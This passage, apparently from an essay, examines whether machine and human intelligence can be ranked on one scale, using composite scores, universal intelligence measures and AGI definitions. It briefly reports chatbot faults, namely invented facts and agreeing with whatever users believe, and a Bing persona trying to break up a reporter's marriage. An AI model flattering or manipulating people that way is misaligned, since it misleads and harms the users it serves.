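Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, went further nine years earlier, calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept in an essay for the online magazine Backchannel on 25 April 2017 (Kelly, 2017). Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that nobody can reduce general intelligence to one quantity without arbitrary choices.

Kelly complains that Bostrom and others draw intelligence as if it were loudness, a single quantity that can keep rising. He compares this with the old idea that evolution is a ladder with humans at the top. Biologists now draw the tree of life as a disk, with the earliest organisms at the centre and every living species on the rim. Cockroaches, clams and people all come from the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so none of them is more evolved than the others. Kelly concludes that, likewise, "there is no ladder of intelligence".

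The fact that two species are equally evolved doesn't prove that they can't be ranked on a scale of intelligence. Cheetahs and tortoises are equally evolved, but cheetahs are faster. We can't tell how two species' abilities compare from how long each has been evolving.

Kelly's challenge is more persuasive. He names eight animals, including an octopus, a squirrel, a parrot and a blue whale, and asks us to rank them by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but much else about its mind is dim compared with ours. Zoologists measure many kinds of animal thinking, and Kelly says that none of their measures puts the eight animals in order of intelligence. But few people would hesitate to rank a nematode below all eight, so we can still rank some animals even if we can't rank all of them.

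*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply published by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, separates two claims that Kelly treats as one. It leaves open whether machine intelligence has many dimensions, but rejects the claim that "smarter than humans" would then be meaningless. It gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting, among other skills. Every major league centre fielder is vastly better at it than the reply's author, because they are far better at every one of those skills.

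Kelly already accepts the premise of this reply. He says that each kind of thinking is a continuum, so one mind can have more of it than another, and a mind with more of every kind would clearly be smarter than us. The version of his essay on his website, The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, lists minds that might one day exist, starting with one like a human mind that answers faster. If its answers were just as good, this mind would dominate ours.

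A commenter on the Princeton CITP post raised a better objection, which is that we know which skills make up playing centre field and can measure them, but it isn't clear that we know the component skills of intelligence nearly as well. A machine might beat us on every skill we had listed and still do worse than us on one we had missed.

Kelly can also reply that a machine with more of everything will never exist. He thinks all designs involve trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't match specialists at their own tasks. He points out that after two hundred years of industry, no machine can beat an average person at every physical task that person does. He therefore expects "extra-human" minds, which would be outside our experience but not superior to us.

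But a trade-off limits what a designer can do with a fixed amount of resources, and people and machines don't have the same amount. A professional athlete who trains for five sports may be worse at each than the specialists are, and still beat an ordinary person at all five. A large enough AI could likewise beat people at every task while losing to a specialized AI at each one. It could also contain the specialized AIs and pick the right one for the job, as Yampolskiy suggests. Kelly may be right that no such machine will be built, but trade-offs alone don't show that.

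### Other critics who keep part of the ranking

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, makes a more limited objection. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a draft of his survey of the field, in which he writes that it is hard to place all possible systems "in a simple hierarchy" and compare any system's level with a human's. He also distinguishes AGI from human-level AI, and he thinks researchers focus on human-level AI because it is a more concrete target.

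In a survey published in *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) suggests that testing for human-level AI might be relatively straightforward. A machine could pass the Turing test, for example, or a robot could graduate from a university. He considers partial progress much harder to measure, which makes sense. Suppose one robot can pass every written exam but can't find its way to lectures, and another has the opposite problem. Both have made some progress towards graduating, but it's hard to say which is closer.

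Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, disputes the idea that people are general intelligences, but he still ranks intelligences. He imagines a company showing off a new AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 or remember a phone number. The company explains that the AI is at human level, and that most people can't do these things either.

Yampolskiy compares minds by the sets of things they can learn. A true AGI could learn anything that can be learned efficiently, and people are below AGI because they can learn only some of it. To show that some tasks are beyond us, he quotes a thought experiment from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon cut a baby's fibres and reconnected them in random order, the same information would reach the brain, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well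 as other people.

This way of comparing minds is dominance with only two scores, "can learn" and "can't learn". It puts AGI above everyone without weighting different abilities, but it leaves many minds unranked because, as Yampolskiy notes, animals can do some things that people can't, and vice versa. His ordering therefore has a top, but the minds below it don't fall into a single ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that there is a top, arguing that no finite being could achieve every goal in every environment.

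LeCun also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which proposes dropping the term AGI. It argues that people seem general only because we don't notice what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess compared with other people but not compared with computers, and writing a program that plays far better than he does is no longer particularly difficult.

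Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Even if Hassabis and Musk are right, their sense of "general" doesn't help rank minds, because a laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable.

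Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the concept of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. They would measure a system by how fast it learns new skills rather than by a checklist, because the list of possible skills never ends.

The goal doesn't need a single scale, because a system that can learn to beat people at every human task will be ahead of them once it has done so, however the tasks are weighted. But the measure, which is how fast a system learns, does need one. Suppose one system learns a new language in a day and a surgical technique in a month, while another takes a month over the language and a day over the surgery. We can't say which learns faster overall until we decide how much each task counts. Goldfeder and colleagues limit their measure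 to tasks with "utility", but they leave others to define utility and say that the choice hardly affects their argument. It would affect any ranking of systems, because it determines which tasks are included.

### From many scores to no ranking

Different composite scores can agree on a ranking, just as height, weight and volume all rank a container ship above a person. So it is a mistake to infer that no ranking is justified because many scores are possible. Kelly makes roughly this inference when he calls "smarter than humans" meaningless.

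When one system dominates another, the weights make no difference, and a little algebra shows why. Write the marks of the better system as *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, those of the other as *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, and the weights as *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. The difference between their weighted totals is

*w*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + …

If the first system dominates, none of the differences in brackets is negative and at least one is positive, so any positive weights give a positive sum. The units don't matter either, because stretching or squeezing the marks for a task still leaves the better performance with the higher mark. So the ranking depends on the list of tasks, but not on the weights and units that make a composite score arbitrary.

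A critic can rightly answer that dominance is rare on a long enough list, since even a chess program beats most people at something. But scores can still agree without dominance, as they did about the machine with one weak spot. In the next set of made-up marks out of ten, Model X counts writing three times as much as the other two tasks, and Model Y does the same for housework.

| | Chess | Writing | Housework | Model X | Model Y |
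|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Chess program | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Chatbot | 5 | 9 | 0 | 6.4 | 2.8 |

The chatbot scores slightly higher than the person on one model and far lower on the other. The person scores higher than the chess program on both. However we divided the remaining weight, the chess program would come out ahead only if chess carried more than 46 per cent of the total, which is implausibly high.

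Model Y therefore undermines the ranking only where it changes the order. A different score alone is not a problem, even if the difference is large. The person scores 6.0 on one model and 7.2 on the other, just as the same temperature has different values in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept a comparison of this kind. They write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Their definition implies that a mind that can achieve fewer kinds of goals in fewer environments has less general intelligence. They add that it would be anthropocentric to demand success at the tasks people favour. But if a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any plausible list of tasks, including lists drawn up without people in mind, a bias towards human tasks can't explain this.

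They are more cautious about chatbots, which they call "arguably still considerably narrower than humans", depending on how one divides up environments, domains and tasks. Such caution is to be expected, because a different division might change the answer.

They also treat familiarity as comparable, even though it depends on many things, including how a mind is built, how fast it works and what habits it has learned. They offer no formula for weighing these, but still say that dogs are more familiar than octopuses in most respects, and that AI is stranger than either. These comparisons are reasonable, so a property can allow some comparisons even if it has many dimensions and no correct weighting.

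This need not defeat the argument, which concludes only that general intelligence "defies nonarbitrary reduction to a single linear quantity". A single scale has to rank every pair of minds, so one pair that we can't rank without an arbitrary choice refutes it in its strict form. It takes more to show that people and a particular AI are such a pair, because a critic has to produce two reasonable lists of tasks, or two reasonable ways of weighting the tasks, with one ranking the AI above people and the other ranking it below.

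Chilson and Schwitzgebel appeal to "almost any plausible metric" and Bostrom to "any reasonable metric", but neither phrase comes with a rule for excluding metrics. This hardly matters when only an absurd metric would reverse the ranking, but when the ranking is close, people who disagree about it can each accuse the other of using an unreasonable metric.

Someone with a definite purpose can avoid much of this quarrel. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest, and a purpose determines which ones those are. A translation agency could test the chatbot on the agency's own work and find it better than its staff, while a cleaning company that did the same could find it useless.

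## Whether AI must pass the human level on the way up

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, denies that AI has to match a normal person before it becomes a superintelligence. People who expect AI to overtake us often assume that it will become like us first, which she calls the Standard View. On this view, developers build an artificial general intelligence that matches a normal person, which then improves itself, faster and faster, until it is a superintelligence. Schneider agrees that a superintelligence would be dangerous and that people might get only one chance to control it.

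### Strict AGI and savant systems

Schneider uses "strict AGI" for AI that behaves indistinguishably from a normal human on cognitive tasks. Only behaviour matters, so a strict AGI could run on algorithms quite unlike a brain's. She contrasts this with a looser sense in which dogs and octopuses also have general intelligence, because they combine information from different senses and respond flexibly to new situations.

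In the looser sense, chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are already general intelligences. They aren't strict AGIs, partly because they are too good at some things. No person can write a ten-page paper in seconds or find ten definitions of AGI online in milliseconds. They also have faults that normal adults don't have. Schneider's list includes invented facts, a habit of agreeing with whatever the user already believes, and erratic behaviour. In February 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney and tried to break up a reporter's marriage. People have plenty of different faults, such as a working memory that holds only about three to seven items.

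Developers could fix all the chatbots' faults and still not have a strict AGI, because the superhuman skills would remain. To meet the definition, a chatbot would have to be worse at what it does best, or "dumbed down", as Schneider puts it. She finds it hard to see why designers would weaken a valuable skill just to fit a definition.

Schneider calls today's chatbots savant systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain that a savant system has at least one ability above the standard of strict AGI and others below it. The name comes from savant syndrome, in which a person with a disability has some extraordinary skill, and they warn that many autistic people dislike the concept because of the stereotypes attached to it. Schneider's wider term, "hyperintelligent", covers both savant systems and superintelligences. She thinks a savant system could grow into a superintelligence without ever being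 a strict AGI.

Designers sometimes want human limits, for instance in a chatbot that has to pass as a person. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025. But a machine only has to hide its unusual skills during the conversation, for instance by answering more slowly than it could.

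A software copy of a human brain would be a better exception. If it ran at normal speed, it would behave like a person from its first day. Schneider's argument allows for this, since she claims only that strict AGI is unnecessary.

She cites Bostrom as a source for the Standard View, but her argument does not refute his chart. The chart requires only that AI reach overall parity with humans, not that it have the same profile of abilities.

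### Crossing the line at a different place

Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain the difference by comparing it to climbing a mountain. A climber who reaches the summit must have passed the three-quarter mark, but needn't have taken the same path as other climbers.

On a map, the contour line at three-quarters of a mountain's height runs all the way around it, so every route from the base to the top crosses that line. If intelligence had a height, human level would be a line like this, and a person's ability profile would be one point on it. A machine would have to cross the line on its way up, but it could cross far from that point, with a very different mix of abilities.

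The intermediate value theorem, a basic result in mathematics, makes this exact. If a quantity changes without jumps, and it starts below some value and ends above it, then it must equal that value at some time in between. Write a machine's abilities at time *t* as *x*₁(*t*), *x*₂(*t*) and so on, and combine them by some continuous rule *C* into a composite score:

*S*(*t*) = *C*(*x*₁(*t*), *x*₂(*t*), …, *x*ₙ(*t*)).

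If the abilities change without jumps, and *S* starts below a person's score and ends above it, then at some time the two scores are equal. On these assumptions, AI can't avoid this overall parity.

A human profile is much harder to match. If the person's abilities are *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the machine must have *x*₁(*t*) = *h*₁, *x*₂(*t*) = *h*₂ and all the rest at the same time *t*. The theorem applies to each ability separately, so an AI that starts behind us in everything and ends up ahead in everything must have equalled us in each ability at some time, but those times need not coincide.

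If there were only one ability, there would be only one time when AI reached the human level, and matching us overall would be the same as matching our profile of abilities. Drawing intelligence as a single line may make these two kinds of matching easy to confuse.

Schneider's point about dumbing down can also be made exact. If a machine passes a person in one ability and none of its abilities ever declines, it can never have that person's profile of abilities, because it would first have to get worse at that ability. Computers passed people at arithmetic before anyone built a chatbot. If arithmetic is on the list of abilities and AI never loses a skill, AI will therefore never have the human profile.

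However, AI sometimes loses skills when developers change to a new technology. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) mention in *Organizing Intelligence* that GPT-3, one of OpenAI's early language models, was poor at maths, though pocket calculators had been good at arithmetic for decades. So AI could in principle match the human profile of skills, but developers have good reasons to restore a lost skill and few reasons to stop exactly at the human level when they do.

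Chilson and Schwitzgebel think comparing intelligence to a mountain gives the single scale too much credit. Surveyors can agree on a mountain's height, but intelligence, they write, has "no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark". Composite scores combine a machine's abilities in different ways, so the same machine can be at different levels on different scores. They can accept the theorem, because it guarantees only that a machine will pass through a given level on whichever score someone has chosen.

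### One machine and many dates

How much this matters depends on how far apart the lines are. Suppose a machine's scores improve as follows, changing in a straight line between the dates, where a person scores 100 on each ability. The numbers are invented.

| Year | Memory | Reasoning | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 90 | 20 |
| 4 | 400 | 150 | 60 |
| 6 | 900 | 300 | 120 |

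The machine is worse than the person at everything in year 0 and better at everything in year 6. The date when it matches the person overall depends on the rule used to compare them.

| Rule | Year of parity | Machine's abilities at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Best ability only | 0.75 | 100, 53, 14 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.9 | 193, 87, 20 |
| At least as good at most abilities | 2.3 | 233, 100, 27 |
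| Geometric mean | 2.7 | 268, 111, 34 |
| Harmonic mean | 3.5 | 353, 136, 51 |
| Worst ability only | 5.3 | 733, 250, 100 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The three abilities total 80 in year 0 and 310 in year 2, a gain of 115 a year, so their total reaches the person's 300 after about 1.9 years. The geometric mean is the cube root of the three abilities multiplied together. It reaches 100 when their product reaches a million, between year 2 (360,000) and year 4 (3.6 million).

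The harmonic mean is three divided by the sum of 1/memory, 1/reasoning and 1/planning, and low scores reduce it more than they reduce the ordinary average. Imas and colleagues use a two-skill version in their economic model of AI because they think poor work in one essential area holds back the whole job. A worker who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has an ordinary average of 5 but a harmonic mean of 1.8.

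The machine's profile doesn't match the person's at any of these dates, because its memory score is always at least four times its planning score, while the person's scores are equal. People differ, so we could count any score from 50 to 150 on each ability as human. The machine would still never qualify, because within that range one score can be at most three times the other.

Under any composite score that rises with each ability, the machine passes the person between the first and last rows of the table. Before year 0.75, all three of the machine's abilities are below the person's level of 100, so its score is lower. By year 5.3, all three have reached 100 and two are well above it, so its score is higher. The machine's score must cross the person's between those dates, and because no ability declines, it crosses only once.

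The last condition matters because a machine that lost one skill while gaining another could match a person in each ability at different times, but never in all of them at once. Some composite measures of ability might then never reach the human level.

There is also a composite for every date in between. For any number *p* other than zero, we can define an average of the abilities *a*, *b* and *c* as

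*M*ₚ = ((*a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ + *c*ᵖ) / 3)^(1/*p*).

This is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches zero, and is the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It is close to the best ability when *p* is very large and close to the worst when *p* is very negative. As *p* falls, the date of parity moves smoothly from year 0.75 to year 5.3.

Few people would defend the rules at either end. A rule that counts only the best ability, for example, would have made a calculator as intelligent as a person. But the arithmetic and harmonic means are both ordinary ways of averaging, and they give dates more than a year and a half apart.

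So the choice of rule matters only between year 0.75 and year 5.3, but it determines when in that period the machine draws level.

The period might also never end. Suppose planning gets stuck at 20 from year 2 onward, while memory and reasoning improve as before. The arithmetic mean still reaches parity at year 1.9 and the geometric mean at about year 3.6, but the harmonic mean can never rise above 60, however much the other two abilities improve. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to have some lasting advantages of this kind. If they are right, whether AI passes the human level at all will depend on how the composite treats weaknesses.

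Genewein and colleagues point out that people also become more capable as their technology and education improve, so they compare AGI with the people of today. If the person in the example gained 10 points a year in each ability, the machine would reach parity by the arithmetic mean at about year 2.4 instead of year 1.9. In year 6 it would still be behind at planning, with 120 points to the person's 160.

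### Releases that skip the human level

The intermediate value theorem applies only to change without jumps, but AI companies release one model and then, some months later, a better one.

Suppose the machine's developers release versions only in years 0, 2, 4 and 6. By the arithmetic mean, the first version scores 27 and the second 103. By the harmonic mean, the second scores 45 and the third 116. By the worst ability, the third scores 60 and the fourth 120. Under each of these rules, one version is below the human level and the next is above it, with no version at that level.

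A commenter on *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a post against using the phrase, finds it useful for imagining systems that are neither obviously below nor obviously above people in broad ability, but accepts that such systems may never exist. The commenter suggests that superintelligence might instead come from systems that were always obviously worse than us in some respects and better in others, or from a sudden jump in ability.

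An unreleased version might fill the gap, because training changes a model in a long series of small steps and a version from partway through could score very close to 100. But some of those steps may have large effects, and developers can also add a new tool or replace the whole design. Genewein and colleagues say that the score behind their continuum of intelligence rises smoothly with computing power "given ideal algorithms", but that progress in real systems may be uneven.

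A jump past the human level is different from fast progress through it. If AI goes from the level of an ordinary adult to Einstein's in a day, a human-level machine exists for that day. But if a release skips the level, people never get to study such a machine, and anyone who planned to start preparing for superintelligence when human-level AI arrived would miss the signal. Schneider also warns against waiting, but for a different reason. She thinks people who wait for strict AGI may overlook the chatbots they already have.

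### Superhuman before the weakest ability catches up

Some writers avoid the problem of weights by counting AI as human-level only when it is at least as good as a person at every skill. AI Impacts (2014) noted that the first machine to meet this definition will probably be much better than people at many skills and may seem "very super-human". The machine in the example scores 733, 250 and 100 when it first meets the definition.

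The AI safety page *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Keep the Future Human, defines "full" AGI as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top human experts. It uses the term as another name for superhuman general-purpose AI.

The result depends on some abilities improving well ahead of others, and there are reasons to expect this of computers. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital systems over brains, including reading speed, thinking speed, memory and the ability to make exact copies of themselves. Current models can already take in several books in seconds. All these advantages increase with computing power, so they would keep growing while developers worked on whatever AI still did badly.

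Goldfeder and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They regard people as specialists, so they see "no reason to expect" the most capable AI to have the same mix of abilities as people.

Training language models on human writing gives us only a weak reason to expect them to have a human mix of strengths and weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues note that this training seems to give models a grasp of human concepts, although they aren't sure it is enough. But a model can learn our concepts without also learning our slow reading and poor memory.

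AI Impacts also considers calling a machine human-level when it is "competitive with a human", with some superhuman talents and some missing skills. It rejects this definition as too hard to pin down. What companies will pay is a poor test, for example, because a company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, though a microscope has no general intelligence. The stricter definition avoids this difficulty, but a machine may meet it very late. AI Impacts warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine meets it.

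The economic model from Imas and colleagues allows different routes to superintelligence, even with only three abilities. Its workers have scores for coding, writing and coordination, which is how well they work with others. "Minimal AGI" matches the average person working alone. "Supercompetent" AI beats everyone at both coding and writing. "Supercooperative" AI coordinates so well that a firm made up of it keeps getting more productive per worker as it grows, whereas human firms eventually stop doing so. Artificial superintelligence is both supercompetent and supercooperative. Developers could reach it by improving the task skills first and coordination second, or the other way round.

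The definitions don't require AI to pass through minimal AGI either. A machine that was brilliant at coding and writing but worse than the average person at coordinating would be supercompetent without ever having been a minimal AGI. All of this is set in an imagined economy, and Imas and colleagues say their scenarios aren't forecasts.

Their example also shows that the "average person" may not resemble any actual person. The imagined economy has six coders who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, six writers with the opposite scores, and two coordinators who score 1 for both. If each person's competence is the harmonic mean of their two scores, the average competence is about 1.7. A machine that scored 1.7 for both coding and writing would match that average, but it would be unlike anyone in the economy. It would also be far behind a team of one coder and one writer, whose scores average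 5 for each skill, giving the team a competence of 5. Anyone forecasting human-level AI therefore also has to specify whether "human" means one person or several.

### Other strengths in place of human skills

AI may be able to do a task without the skill that people use to do it. Ben Millwood argues in *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that AI can often use some other strength instead.

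His first example is chess. When a computer first beat the world's best players, those players probably still had better intuition about the game, but the computer won because it could search through so many more moves. Later, Go programs beat the best human players despite a weakness that even intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. Millwood recalls, without being sure of the details, that the programs failed at something like counting the stones needed to complete a loop, a skill anyone would have guessed a champion needed.

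How far this can go depends on how the skills combine in a task. Suppose a task needs two skills and a person scores 100 on both. If a machine is weaker at one, the table shows how high it must score on the other to do the task as well as the person.

| Weaker skill | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Worst skill only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 125 | 133 | Impossible |
| 60 | 140 | 167 | 300 | Impossible |
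| 50 | 150 | 200 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 20 | 180 | 500 | Impossible | Impossible |

In a task that follows the arithmetic mean, a machine can make up for almost any weakness with strength elsewhere. In a task that follows the harmonic mean, it can make up for a small weakness, but if it has half the human level in one skill, it can't match the person however strong its other skills are. Chess turned out to be closer to the first kind. Go was too, until opponents learned to exploit the programs' weaknesses. Which mean fits depends on the task, so people can find out by testing machines on it, without deciding which skill matters more to intelligence.

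AI research is the task that matters most for an intelligence explosion, and nobody knows which kind of task it is. Millwood asks whether AI could replace a good researcher's taste in choosing what to work on by trying every promising direction at once. This seems most likely to work where each attempt takes little time and computing power and a computer can check the result. It would work less well where a single experiment took months or used a large share of a company's computers. Any part of the research that still needed people would become a bottleneck, and Millwood doubts that AI could sustain a dramatic speedup without removing it.

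Even so, Millwood doesn't think universal human-level ability is the milestone to watch for. An AI that was only human-level in every respect, including its speed and running costs, would add no more to research than hiring one more person. He argues that if AI does speed up research enormously, it will be because a system comes close enough to being a researcher to use the advantages it already has, such as broad knowledge or being cheap to copy.

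## Whether any overall measure can avoid arbitrary choices

Any claim that an AI has matched humans overall relies on a composite score, which depends on someone's choice of tasks, units, weights and combining rule. These choices undermine the idea of a single scale only if other, equally reasonable choices would rank two minds differently. Defenders of the single scale can hope that theory or evidence will settle these choices, and several researchers have proposed measures that might do so.

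### Scales that rank and scales that measure distance

Finishing positions in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the runners but not how far apart they finished. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale because its steps are equal. Length also has a true zero, so we can say that one plank is twice as long as another. The psychologist S. S. Stevens called scales of this kind ratio scales.

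Adding marks from different tests makes sense only if the size of the gaps between marks is meaningful. If two tests only rank the systems that take them, a higher mark shows that one system did better than another, but not by how much.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Total | Total if every 2 becomes a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| System B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Changing every 2 to a 3 keeps the order on both tests, so on an ordinal scale the new marks are as good as the old ones. But the change makes System B the winner instead of System A.

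*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score that depends on an arbitrary choice. It marks a system 0, 0.5 or 1 in each domain, on what the paper calls an ordinal scale, and then averages the marks. Half the score comes from reasoning and half from sensing and moving. A system with full marks for reasoning and none for sensing and moving scores 0.5, and so does a system with the middle mark in every domain. But an ordinal scale fixes only the order of the marks, so the middle mark could just as well be 0.2. The second system would then score 0.2, while the first would still score 0.5.

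We could try to avoid units by combining only the rankings, for example by giving each system points for its position on each test. Suppose three tests rank the systems A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. But without C, A would have beaten B on three tests out of five, so adding a third, weaker system changed which of the other two is ahead.

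The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can combine any set of test rankings of three or more systems into one consistent ranking while meeting three conditions. If every test ranks one system above another, the overall ranking should too. The order of two systems should depend only on how the tests order those two. And no single test should decide the whole ranking.

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. It doesn't apply to an average of marks, which also uses the distances between marks. A consistent overall score therefore requires units that are comparable from one test to another.

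### Weighting every computable task

The most ambitious attempt to settle all four choices comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed a measure for all kinds of systems in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It is the score behind Google DeepMind's continuum of machine intelligence. For an agent π, the formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ.

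An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. It is computable if a program could simulate it. Since the sum includes every computable environment, nobody has to draw up a list of tasks.

*V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the score, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth. Simple environments therefore count for most of the score.

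The difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Mathematicians define *K* using a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines. Each can run the others' programs using a compiler, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any *K*. For many purposes this hardly matters. For example, if we use program length to predict a sequence of digits, changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors, however long the sequence is.

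In the intelligence measure, though, program length is an exponent. Adding ten bits to an environment's program divides its weight by 1,024, and adding a hundred divides it by about 10³⁰. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for pressing the right, and another does the opposite. If the first has a 2-bit program and the second a 5-bit program, an agent that always presses left scores 1/4 across the pair, and one that always presses right scores 1/32. Choosing a machine that swaps the two program lengths would reverse these scores.

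Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how much an arbitrary choice of machine can undermine a measure that Hutter had helped to invent. They studied AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure uses the same machine that defines AIXI.

Whatever first move AIXI makes, we can describe an environment where that move leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first move leads to a reward of 1 forever. A weighting can give this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight and still give every other environment some weight, as the measure requires. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent with a different first move scores at least 0.999.

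Leike and Hutter showed that any behaviour a program could produce, including doing nothing, gets almost the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence score under some weighting of environments. If agents have a limited lifetime, some weighting gives them all the same score. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Dominance needs no weights, but Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents would act differently in some situation, there is an environment that leads both of them into it and then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first agent's move and 0 forever for any other. Another environment does the same for the second agent's move. A chess champion therefore doesn't dominate a program that resigns on its first move, because some environment rewards resigning. Anyone who says that one mind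 dominates another must be considering a narrower set of tasks.

A defender can answer that these examples are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural, and hoped their results would help the search for a natural one. The search has gone badly. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by looking at how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he needed doesn't exist.

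Another idea is to admit only machines that need a short compiler to run on some reference machine. But the choice of reference machine is then arbitrary, as Leike and Hutter and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) both point out. This rule would also still admit some rigged machines. One of the machines in the 2015 paper sends AIXI to hell for departing from a chosen behaviour, unless the expected reward from that behaviour is already below a small threshold. If the threshold is a thousandth, this machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

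A more promising restriction is to pair every environment with a twin that reverses its rewards, and give both the same weight. An agent that acts at random or does nothing then scores exactly one half, because whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the twin. Only agents that react to what happens to them can do better. This removes the silliest results, but it leaves open how much mazes should count compared with chess.

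The defender can also ask how much the reasonable machines differ. Suppose they never disagree by more than 10 bits about the length of a program. Changing the machine can then raise or lower any weight by a factor of at most 1,024. If one agent's weighted gains over another are more than about a million times its weighted losses (1,024 × 1,024), the order is the same on every reasonable machine. A margin that large is needed only in the worst case, where changing the machine lowers the weight of every environment that favours the better agent by the full factor and raises the weight of every environment that favours its rival by the same factor.

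The measure also requires choosing how much early rewards count compared with later ones. Leike and Hutter assume that distant rewards count for very little. An agent could then get close to the top score by memorizing AIXI's first moves and acting arbitrarily afterwards, which few people would call intelligent.

Majumdar's preprint *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a related argument without using program lengths. It defines AGI by several requirements, including breadth, adaptability and robustness, and argues that none of them means anything until someone specifies how often each kind of task comes up. It also argues that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can mean a system no longer qualifies as AGI.

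The second claim matters mainly for systems near the pass mark. If marks run from 0 to 1, moving 1 per cent of the weight from some tasks to others changes the average by at most 0.01, so a system far above the pass mark would still pass. The dependence on the mix of tasks is harder to avoid, because without a mix there is no average to compare with the pass mark.

### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

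Psychologists have spent a century working out which abilities to test in people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses their results to measure AI. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of an educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent is AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most major IQ tests now follow. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The researchers use ten broad abilities and give each 10 per cent of the total. They tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and GPT-5, its leading model when they wrote the paper.

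| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Even with a well-tested theory, somebody had to decide what to leave out. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that one standard version of the theory has sixteen broad abilities and Hendrycks and colleagues omit six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They wanted to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. If all sixteen counted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on the extra six, its total would fall from 57 to 36 per cent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*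 draws on the same theory but bases half of its score on the body.

The theory doesn't supply the weights either. It comes from studying how people's test results vary together, which can show that memory and reasoning are separate abilities, but not how much weight each should get. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they describe their weights as "one of many possible configurations".

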